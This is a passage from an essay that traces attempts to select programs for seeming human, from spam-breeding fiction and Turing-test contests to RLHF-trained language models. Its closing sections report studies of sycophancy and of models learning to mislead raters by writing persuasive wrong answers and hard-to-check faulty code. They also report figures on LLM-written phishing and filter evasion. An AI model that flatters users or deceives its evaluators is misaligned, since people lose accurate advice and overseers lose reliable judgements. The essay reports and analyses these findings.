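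SSA has a different weakness, because its answers depend on the reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated this with an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in room 7. If your reference class includes everybody, under SSA you should be 99% confident of heads, because being in one of the first ten rooms would be unusual after tails. If it includes only people in the first ten rooms, the answer is 50%. SIA gives 50% either way.

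### What octopuses and crows can show

If SIA is right, Hard Intelligence is not a problem for the evolutionary argument. Under SSA, one has to look for evidence that the selection effect can't have produced. That effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere.

Intelligence also evolved in other lineages, at least up to a point. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some ability to use tools. Moravec describes one that spent a long time probing a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, then returned from its lair and pulled out the cork. Crows, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and one named Betty bent a wire into a hook to fetch food.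 These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's brain to a crow's.

This evidence could mislead in several ways. A crow's brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks. The common ancestor also already had neurons, which may have been extremely hard to evolve. It might have had a less obvious advantage too. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. In a set of slides, Shulman concludes that either human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve, or the step up from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus is hard, or our distant ancestor had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

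No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to reach it may usually prevent a second from doing so, as humans have wiped out their closest competitors and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

### Evidence from the timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life on Earth had taken about half the Sun's expected lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it was much longer, and that intelligence does not evolve in the time available on most planets like Earth.

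He suggested that the delay came from a few hard steps, which he defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as ones that are "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson compared them to several locks that someone has one hour to open by trial and error. If we hear only about the attempts that succeed, a lock that usually takes 100 hours will look much like one that usually takes ten, because both were opened within the hour. In the successful attempts, the time left at the end is also, on average, about as long as the time taken to open each hard lock.

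This gives a way to estimate the number of hard steps, though not how hard they were. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and intelligence needs n hard steps, then among the planets that succeed, the share that have done so by time t is roughly

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did. With a hundred steps, about one in five billion would have. Carter originally proposed one or two steps, when he thought Earth would stay habitable until the Sun was about 10 billion years old. He later raised the number to five or six.

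The timing therefore rules out a history in which evolution needed extraordinary luck hundreds of times. It doesn't rule out Hard Intelligence, because a single step could be improbable enough to make it true. Which step that was matters a great deal for AI, because engineers can skip the origin of life but may not be able to skip a step that produced a better kind of brain.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposed that there may have been no hard steps. On their view, humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but if they are right, the near-coincidence he noticed no longer shows that intelligence is unlikely. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, a defence of Carter's model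 published later that year, replies that hard steps are also the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens. Mills and colleagues point out that people have searched only a small part of the space where such signs might be.

They also compared eight published lists of possible hard steps and found only two candidates on all eight, the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing model that at most one hard step has happened since then, though even one would make evolution much harder to repeat.

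## AI evolved from spam: Cory Doctorow's story and Charles Stross's forecast

Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom treated computing power as the main obstacle to repeating evolution. "Pester Power" (2008), a very short story by the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In it, Annalisa Mor, a 20-year-old hacker, thinks that computing is cheap but human judgement is expensive. She gets that judgement free from people deleting spam. The story is probably the clearest account of selection for human-seeming behaviour.

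### The plan in "Pester Power"

Police arrest Annalisa in Manhattan in June 2013. Her botnet, a network of hijacked computers, has been sending out new kinds of spam every day for months. She tells her lawyer that spam was never the purpose, and explains her reasoning:

1. Nobody will ever write an AI by hand, because intelligence comes from evolution and not from planning.
2. An evolutionary search can find programs that no person would have thought of, as long as something scores the candidates fairly.
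3. A computer can score only what somebody has defined in numbers, and nobody has defined intelligence that way.
4. People are the world's best judges of intelligence, so they could do the scoring.
5. The search needs more judgements than anyone could pay for, but people judge spam unpaid every time they decide whether to delete a message.

Her program therefore creates many chatbots and sends them out. Each one emails somebody, joins a chat room or posts on a message board, and tries to pass as human. It keeps up the conversation until someone deletes it, marks it as spam or throws it out of the room, and then it reports how long it lasted. The program copies the bots that lasted longest, makes random changes to the copies and sends those out.

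Survival time is a better score than an interrogator's verdict in Turing's imitation game because it allows selection to begin before any bot can pass as human. Suppose four bots last 5, 8, 20 and 45 seconds. An interrogator would fail all four, but Annalisa's program can keep the two that lasted longest and discard the others.

It eventually produces Lumpy, which Annalisa demonstrates to a judge and a group of security officials. Lumpy is in a chat room, posing as a beginner who can't get some encryption software to load. She spots it because its spelling and punctuation are too good for a chat room. When she greets it privately, it replies faster than anyone could type, gushes about how glad it is to see her, and reveals that there are other AIs. Other people had the same idea before she did, and the AIs are now making more of themselves.

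Doctorow never explains how a score for not being deleted gave Lumpy affection or a will of its own. A bot only has to sound affectionate to survive a conversation. The plot works only if sounding human for long enough requires a mind, an assumption that Block attacked with his table of replies.

### How long a generation would take

When Annalisa describes an ordinary evolutionary search, scored by a computer, she gives it 10 trillion candidates in each generation. Suppose people had to judge that many. If all eight billion people on Earth judged 50 messages a day, one generation would take

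$$\frac{10^{13}}{8 \times 10^{9} \times 50} = 25 \ \text{days}$$

That allows fewer than 15 generations a year. Karl Sims ran 100 generations of his swimming creatures in about three hours, but 100 generations here would take almost seven years. The burden on each person would be small if a glance were enough. Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) puts the average time to recognise and discard a spam message at 4.4 seconds, so 50 of them would take less than four minutes. Fifty conversations of five minutes, the length in Turing's forecast, would take more than four hours a day.

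A single conversation is also a very noisy measurement, because the same bot might reach a lonely person with a free evening or someone clearing an inbox on the train. If a bot is equally likely to be deleted at every moment, the standard deviation of its survival times will be about equal to their mean. Being fairly confident that one bot lasts 10% longer than another would then take roughly 800 conversations with each, and detecting a 1% difference would take 80,000 with each. Testing 10 trillion candidates 800 times each would take 55 years.

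A search can make progress without ranking every candidate correctly, though. Suppose each bot gets one conversation and the 10% with the longest conversations survive. A bot that is 10% better than the rest will survive about 12.3% of the time instead of 10%, so its descendants will multiply slightly faster than the others. They would need about 140 generations, or nearly ten years, to make up half the population. The improvement would spread sooner if it appeared in many bots independently.

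Annalisa would do much better with a smaller population. In 2008, researchers at two Californian universities took over part of Storm, a real botnet, and used it to send almost 350 million emails advertising a fake pharmacy. Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) reports that this took 26 days and that less than a quarter of the emails reached anyone's mail program. At most 3.4 million emails a day therefore got through, enough to test about 4,000 bots 800 times each. A generation a day is a practical speed for a search if the recipients answer. But most people who get spam never write back, and a bot can't show much intelligence in an opening message.

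### What else would keep a bot alive

The bigger problem is that the score mostly measures whether people want a message, whoever or whatever wrote it. People delete advertisements that humans wrote, and they keep receipts and delivery notices that they know came from a machine.

A bot could also last longer without getting better at conversation. It could wait a day before each reply, or sit silently in a busy chat room where nobody would notice it. Annalisa could prevent this by counting exchanges instead of seconds, but then a bot might do well by asking vague questions. *Roar so wildly*, an earlier essay by Brunton, is a conversation with a chatbot called Alcibiades, which picks out words from Brunton's remarks and asks him to go on. He tells it that this is enough to keep him talking. Perhaps the best trick would be to pass messages between two strangers, so that each was talking to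 a human.

Annalisa has noticed one such trick. Lumpy likes to rant, and she explains that it is much harder to tell an angry person from "a software agent with a potty mouth". People don't expect an angry speaker to answer questions or keep to the subject. Selection for survival might well produce angry talk long before it produced understanding, just as other evolutionary searches have produced unwanted ways to score highly.

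### Tests that a program can mark

Five years before the story, a group of computer scientists had tried to design tests that a machine could pass only by solving a real problem in AI. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") typically asks a visitor to a website to type a distorted word, and a program marks the answer. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues explained in *CAPTCHA* (2003) that most people must be able to pass the test, and that any program that passes it must be usable to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test therefore keeps bots out of a website until someone writes a program that can pass it, which would be an advance in AI.

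The test doesn't have to be perfect, because a website can repeat it. A program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. But the test's workings must be public, apart from the random choices made in each round. Von Ahn and colleagues imagined a test that shows either a paragraph from a secret book or one written by the best available text generator, and asks whether it makes sense. In 2003, no program could write a paragraph that made sense, so people would have found the test easy. But an attacker who got hold of the book could pass by looking up each paragraph, without making any progress in AI.

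Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori, at Berkeley, soon gave the argument some support by writing a program that broke Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that Yahoo was using, more than 80% of the time. *Up to the Challenge*, a report on the result, quotes von Ahn, one of the inventors of CAPTCHAs, as wanting people to break the tests because that meant doing good AI. Malik and Mori had made real progress, but only in reading distorted text. Breaking a CAPTCHA can advance AI only on the problem the test is based on, and the inventors had not found a way to base one on understanding or writing language.

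CAPTCHAs showed that people on the web will do useful work unpaid. *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a version that showed visitors words from old books that scanning software had failed to read, and used their answers to transcribe the books. Different people's readings can be compared because a scanned word has a right answer, but Annalisa has no such check on why somebody deleted a message.

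### Spammers against filters

Other writers expected spam filters to advance AI in the same way. The blog post *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2004, started from an article about CAPTCHAs and predicted that filters would analyse grammar, that spammers would respond with better sentence generators, and that the two sides would "co-evolve machine intelligence". This intelligence would then send a robot assassin back in time to kill Thomas Bayes, the mathematician whose theorem the filters used. Techdirt's *Small Step For Spam, Giant Leap For AI?* made a similar suggestion, also partly as a joke.

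The British science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the idea its best-known form in a blog post of 22 December 2010. He argued that AI, if it was possible at all, would probably appear first in spam. Spammers were writing software to produce messages that could pass a Turing test, and filter developers were writing software to administer one. Each side had a strong incentive to beat the other, as predators and prey do. Stross expected this contest to lead to the "Spamularity", in which parasitic messages disguised as human ones would dominate public conversation.

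His version replaces Annalisa's human judges with programs, which can mark millions of messages an hour without stopping. It also offers a way to score early candidates, which is otherwise difficult. A crude filter lets through slightly improved spam, a better filter then passes only spam that is slightly better still, and the standard rises only as fast as the spammers can meet it. This is the graded series of problems that Minsky thought a learning system would normally need.

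By 2010, software already did most of the judging of what was spam. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported that his filter caught more than 99.7% of spam. Filters like his count how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in the user's ordinary mail, then use these frequencies to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. In Graham's mail, "madam" and "guarantee" were signs of spam, while the name of a programming language suggested a genuine message.

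Spammers did adapt, but to the filter. They first padded their messages with random words from a dictionary. This achieved little, because most dictionary words are so rare that a filter has no evidence about them either way. Spammers then used a program to chop up novels and poems, which contain common words in natural proportions. Brunton traced one 45-word message to four books, including Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*. Such a message could get past a filter, although no human reader would mistake it for a letter. *Roar so wildly* describes a botnet whose software tested its messages against filters and changed its output accordingly. That is close to the arms race Stross described, but it favoured text acceptable to a word-counting program.

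### Why spam stayed bad

The linguist Mark Liberman replied to Stross the next day in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. He objected that spam wasn't getting any better. He had recently received a flood of comments from a program that replaced words with supposed synonyms. It had turned the sender's name, Frank, into "stamp" in one comment and "frankfurter" in another. Liberman said that if a student had submitted this program in an undergraduate AI class 20 years earlier, he would have given it a C out of pity.

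One of Liberman's readers objected that Stross was talking about the future, so the poor quality of spam in 2010 proved little. That is fair, but Liberman also suggested why spam was poor. He suspected that spammers gained much more from spreading messages widely than from making them good, and that the qualities they did improve had little to do with seeming human. Other readers compared spam to fish that lay so many eggs that their offspring don't need to be clever.

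The figures from the Storm experiment support him. The researchers' 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth just over $2,700 according to CircleID, or about $7.70 per million emails. Making the messages twice as persuasive would have earned a spammer another $7.70 per million, but so would sending a second million from hijacked computers, which would have taken almost no work. Sales would also have been a very poor fitness function, because if 4,000 different bots had shared those 28 sales, nearly all of them would have scored zero.

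For some frauds, seeming credible is a disadvantage. Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), pointed out that a swindler loses time on everyone who replies but never pays. An absurd story about a dead prince's fortune drives away all but the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

In a made-up example, a swindler can send a million people either a plausible email or an absurd one. Each victim eventually pays $1,000, and the swindler must correspond with everyone who replies.

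| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per correspondence | Profit at 10 cents per correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 90 | –$110,000 | $89,000 |
| Absurd | 200 | 50 | $46,000 | $49,980 |

When a person has to write the replies, absurd spam emails make money and plausible ones lose it. If a machine can write the replies for a few cents, plausible emails become the better choice. But selection by profit could not have made conversation this cheap, since it gave spammers no reason to take the first steps towards automating it.

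### Language models take over the writing

Conversation became easy to automate when AI companies released general-purpose language models. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) warned in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that one scammer could now run hundreds or thousands of frauds in parallel, in every language.

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how widely spammers had adopted language models. They studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a given email came from a language model, but almost none did before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers used those earlier emails to check how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated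 by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models had written 51% of the spam. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

The researchers considered these estimates conservative, and the estimates exclude any emails convincing enough to get past Barracuda. The machine-written messages were more formal than the human ones and contained fewer mistakes, but they conveyed about the same sense of urgency. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and had kept their old strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

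Better wording helps spam get past filters. When researchers had a language model reword spam, the filter SpamAssassin accepted up to 74% of the results as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% when they swapped words using a dictionary. The rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, about 200 times what an email earned in the Storm experiment, so a spammer selling pills would have to send each version to many people. Fraud aimed at individuals brings in more per message. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* tested emails written to trick a particular person into clicking a link. The study, reported in 2026, found that fully automated emails succeeded 54% of the time, the same rate as emails by human experts, and estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

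Such emails may work because they use information about the recipient, rather than because they seem human. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* sent emails to 7,700 people, tailoring some with personal information that a program had found on the web. The tailored emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones.

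In a social-media thread from about late 2025, cstross, apparently Charles Stross, wrote that "We have hit the spamularity" and called language models spam generators. He was partly right, since machine-written messages that pass for human are now common. But the models that write them were trained by AI companies, not bred by spammers. The companies trained them to predict text, and later to produce answers that people rated highly. One of Liberman's readers, who signed himself Barry, came closest to predicting this in 2010. He wrote that building a system able to invent new spam techniques by itself was so difficult that AI researchers would probably manage it before spammers did.

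Annalisa was right that nobody would write an AI by hand, but a computer didn't need people to judge each attempt, as she thought it would. Language models learned to predict text that people had already written, usually for someone else to read, so a program could score billions of predictions without sending anybody a message.

Spammers now run something like her experiment on a small scale. According to Barracuda, they appear to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. If so, people who click or delete are helping to select spam without knowing it, much as she planned. But they are only selecting among wordings, which doesn't change the language model that wrote them.

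## What happened when programs were rewarded for seeming human

Since the 1960s, programmers have been writing programs that people mistake for human, and contest organisers later offered prizes for them. Nobody has bred chatbots by the trillion, as Annalisa does in "Pester Power", but AI companies now train language models on human ratings, which is the closest anyone has come to her plan on a large scale.

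### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA in 1966. It held typed conversations, and in its best-known role it played a psychotherapist. It produced each reply by rule:

1. It searched the person's sentence for keywords on a list and chose the one with the highest rank.
2. It compared the sentence with patterns stored under that keyword. "It seems that you hate me" fits the pattern "... you ... me".
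3. It copied the word between "you" and "me" into a stock reply and typed "What makes you think I hate you?" Other rules swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your".
4. If it found no keyword, it returned to an earlier remark or typed something like "Please go on".

Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

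The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby designed his program PARRY to imitate a paranoid patient. In 1972, psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Real paranoid patients also dodge questions and change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would need only a typewriter with no computer attached.

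### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, established an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, first held in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes that first contest, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each program or person discussed a single topic, and the judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human, then marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

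The programs relied on ELIZA's old methods, yet judges rated them human 8 times out of 60. Five of those ratings were for the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges thought a woman discussing Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

Shieber objected that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. Weintraub's program could ignore a question or reply with nonsense, and this would pass as whimsy. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding an elegant loophole. He also thought that the contest had no clear purpose and that the technology was not ready for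 it.

The organisers later allowed any topic, and the entrants found other ways to limit what their programs had to handle. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner expressed strong views on President Clinton, and the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. A program that expresses strong views can keep the conversation on subjects its programmers have prepared, and judges wouldn't expect a castaway child to know much. The contest ran until 2019, and nobody won the $100,000 that Loebner had set aside for a program that passed the full test.

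One can think of the Loebner Prize as a very slow evolutionary search in which programmers supplied the mutations and judges selected among the programs once a year. The search produced tricks well before anything like a general ability to learn, as the argument about Block's table suggested it would.

### Eugene Goostman

Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues gave their chatbot, Eugene Goostman, the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused his ignorance and his mistakes in English. In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where the program convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it beat 30%, a figure they took from Turing's forecast. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* still counts the result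 as a pass.

If one judge had decided differently, the score would have been exactly 30%. With so few judges, a program with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 51% could easily have got the same result. More seriously, judges who expect little from a foreign child will accept answers they would not accept from an adult.

### The BotPrize

The BotPrize was a contest for bots, or computer-controlled characters, in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. From 2008 to 2012 it offered a grand prize to any bot that players took for human more than half the time. From 2010, people and bots played in the same matches, and everyone carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. A player who tagged an opponent correctly killed them and gained ten points, while a player who tagged wrongly died and lost ten.

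Two bots won in 2012. The table gives the share of tags that said "human".

| Player | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, on average | 50% | 40% |
| MirrorBot | – | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 27.3% | 51.9% |
| Best other bot | 31.8% | 36.0% |

Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that the winning scores came from only 23 tags for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2. The scores work out to 12 and 14 "human" tags, so one fewer would have put either bot below half. The gap between the winners and the other bots is large, but the scores are too imprecise to show that the winners seemed more human than people did.

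UT^2 was partly a product of evolutionary search. In *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe the 2011 version, in which each behaviour came from one of three sources:

| Behaviour | Source |
|---|---|
| Choosing how to move in a fight | Evolved neural network |
| Exploring the arena and getting unstuck | Recordings of human players, with scripts as a backup |
| Priorities, when to tag an opponent, when to stand and watch | Written by hand |

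The evolved network received information about nearby walls and opponents, then chose whether to approach, retreat, sidestep, stand still or fetch an item. The first networks had only inputs and outputs, with few connections. Mutations changed the strength of a connection or added a connection or unit. Each network fought the game's own bots and got three scores, for damage dealt, damage received and collisions with the arena. One network ranked above another only if it was at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A reckless fighter and a cautious one could both survive, because neither ranked above the other.

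The networks evolved to fight well, and no human judge took part in the selection. The researchers added the human limitations themselves. Jacob Schrum explained in UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) that a bot rewarded only for eliminating enemies would evolve perfect aim, which would give it away. The team made the bot's aim worse at long range and during fast movement, and wrote rules against unnatural moves, such as backing into a wall. For exploring, they recorded people running through empty arenas so that the bot wouldn't copy dodging, which would look odd with no enemy around.

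His colleague Risto Miikkulainen told UT Austin that a network evolved for skill "also acted much like humans do", so there was no need to reward it for resembling recordings of people. That may be true of movement in a fight, but the network could choose only from moves that people make, and rules blocked the most robotic of those. The contest is therefore weak evidence that a search for skill alone will produce human-seeming behaviour.

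MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, won without using artificial evolution. *MirrorBot* describes how the bot imitated the behaviour of other players. ELIZA had done much the same with users' words, and in both cases people saw signs of a mind in their own behaviour or words.

### Language models in a three-party test

By the 2020s, language models could converse well enough for a much stricter test. Early versions of this test paired each judge with one partner, either a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and real people for human only 67% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) mentions an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified bots correctly in 60% of games. Judges in both tests had to compare their partner with an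 imagined human or machine.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a three-party test in 2025 and published it with an added experiment as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge had two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, then chose which one was human. A machine that judges could not distinguish from people would be chosen half the time. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as judges and as the people the judges talked to.

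Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA served as a baseline to check that the judges were paying attention.

| Machine | Students chose it | Online judges chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
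| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four when it used the persona, but without it the model did not do significantly better than a program from 1966. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona because it worked best in an exploratory study of five sets of instructions and seven models. This was selection for human-seeming behaviour, though it lasted only one generation and was among instructions rather than programs.

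The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of writing. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few did so. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they thought an AI would not be.

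Turing thought that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic. General knowledge can now reveal a machine too, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that the person or machine being questioned was human. The test still requires fluent conversation, which ruled out every program before language models. But once several machines can hold a conversation, the winner is the one that best fits what judges think people are like. This is how GPT-4.5, which was told to act like an introverted teenager, could beat real people, who had no such instructions.

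Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

### Tests with other judges

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to be worse at passing as human in Finnish, because it would have been trained on less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for the task. In 36 games with no time limit, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 could not decide. With so few games, it is still possible that Finnish judges are right twice as often as they are wrong, but the results did not show the clear advantage for judges that the researchers had predicted.

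Slang misled the Finnish judges most. Sixteen of them took spoken-style Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts on single answers. Only 2 of those verdicts were right and 15 were wrong, because the slang usually came from the model. In earlier experiments, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the best way to identify the pretenders.

Programs can be better than people at telling humans from machines. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked programs to pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's test.

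| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original test | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. But it identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, whereas Claude did so every time. The models that fooled people therefore still differed from them, but in ways that human judges don't notice. At that point, human verdicts could no longer guide a search that relied on them, although many differences remained.

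People still did better than AI judges with spoken dialogue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45%. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks such as describing pictures and estimating colours, with 1,916 human judges and more than 72,000 tests.

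### From human text to human ratings

Language models come to seem human mainly by learning to predict text that people wrote. To predict a teenager's next message, a model has to give a high probability to the slang, the missing comma and the change of subject. It learns from billions of examples to continue the writing of many kinds of people. But because such a model only continues text, it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

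Companies then adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the model trained on these.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them.
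3. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that would predict the rankings.
4. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Four ranked answers provide 6 comparisons and nine provide 36, so the contractors supplied somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million. After that, the reward model could stand in for them as often as necessary. Annalisa needed a new human verdict for every bot she tested, but OpenAI needed only enough verdicts to train an imitation of the judge.

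The mathematics is close to that of natural selection. Training includes a penalty, with a strength β, for moving too far from the original model. With perfect training, the new probability of an answer would be

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

This is also how a population changes when each variant leaves offspring in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. As in breeding, any trait that pleases the judge becomes more common. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and is frank in the rest, and flattery scores three points higher. With β set to 1, the odds of flattery over frankness increase about twentyfold, and flattery rises to 69% of answers.

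The differences from Annalisa's plan are just as important. Her bots start from nothing and change at random, while a language model can already write thousands of sensible answers before anyone rates it. Gradient descent then calculates how to change every parameter, which random mutation can't do. The raters also choose the better answer rather than the one that seems more human. Companies usually want an assistant that is polite and admits to being an AI, which probably helps explain why GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did so badly without a persona. The persona seems to bring back ways of writing the model learned from human text.

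### Competence and flattery

Rewarding a model for winning people's approval can make it more useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, adjusted in this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On a test of common misconceptions, the adjusted models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Most of the knowledge must have come from the earlier training on text, since a few hundred thousand comparisons could not have supplied it. Training on the ratings taught the models to use that knowledge to answer questions.

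Rewarding programs for approval also rewards flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that all five AI assistants they examined tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer in the human ratings they analysed. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that supported their mistake over a correct one.

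Ratings are least reliable when the rater can't easily check the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After training on approval, the model convinced people more often but was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty code that was harder to check. In mathematics and programming, companies can avoid some of this problem by rewarding answers that pass an automatic test, but no such test exists for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

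In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger, then began withdrawing it within days. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. Those users judged it much as Annalisa's recipients judged her bots, by whether they enjoyed the conversation.

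*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) measured how this kind of approval affects people. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

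## Copied minds in fiction and forecasts, from 1929 on

Copying a brain would start from a mind that already exists, whereas evolutionary search and training have to find one among countless possible programs. Writers took about sixty years to develop this idea, and the first of them wanted to keep the original brain rather than copy it.

### Living brains in cylinders

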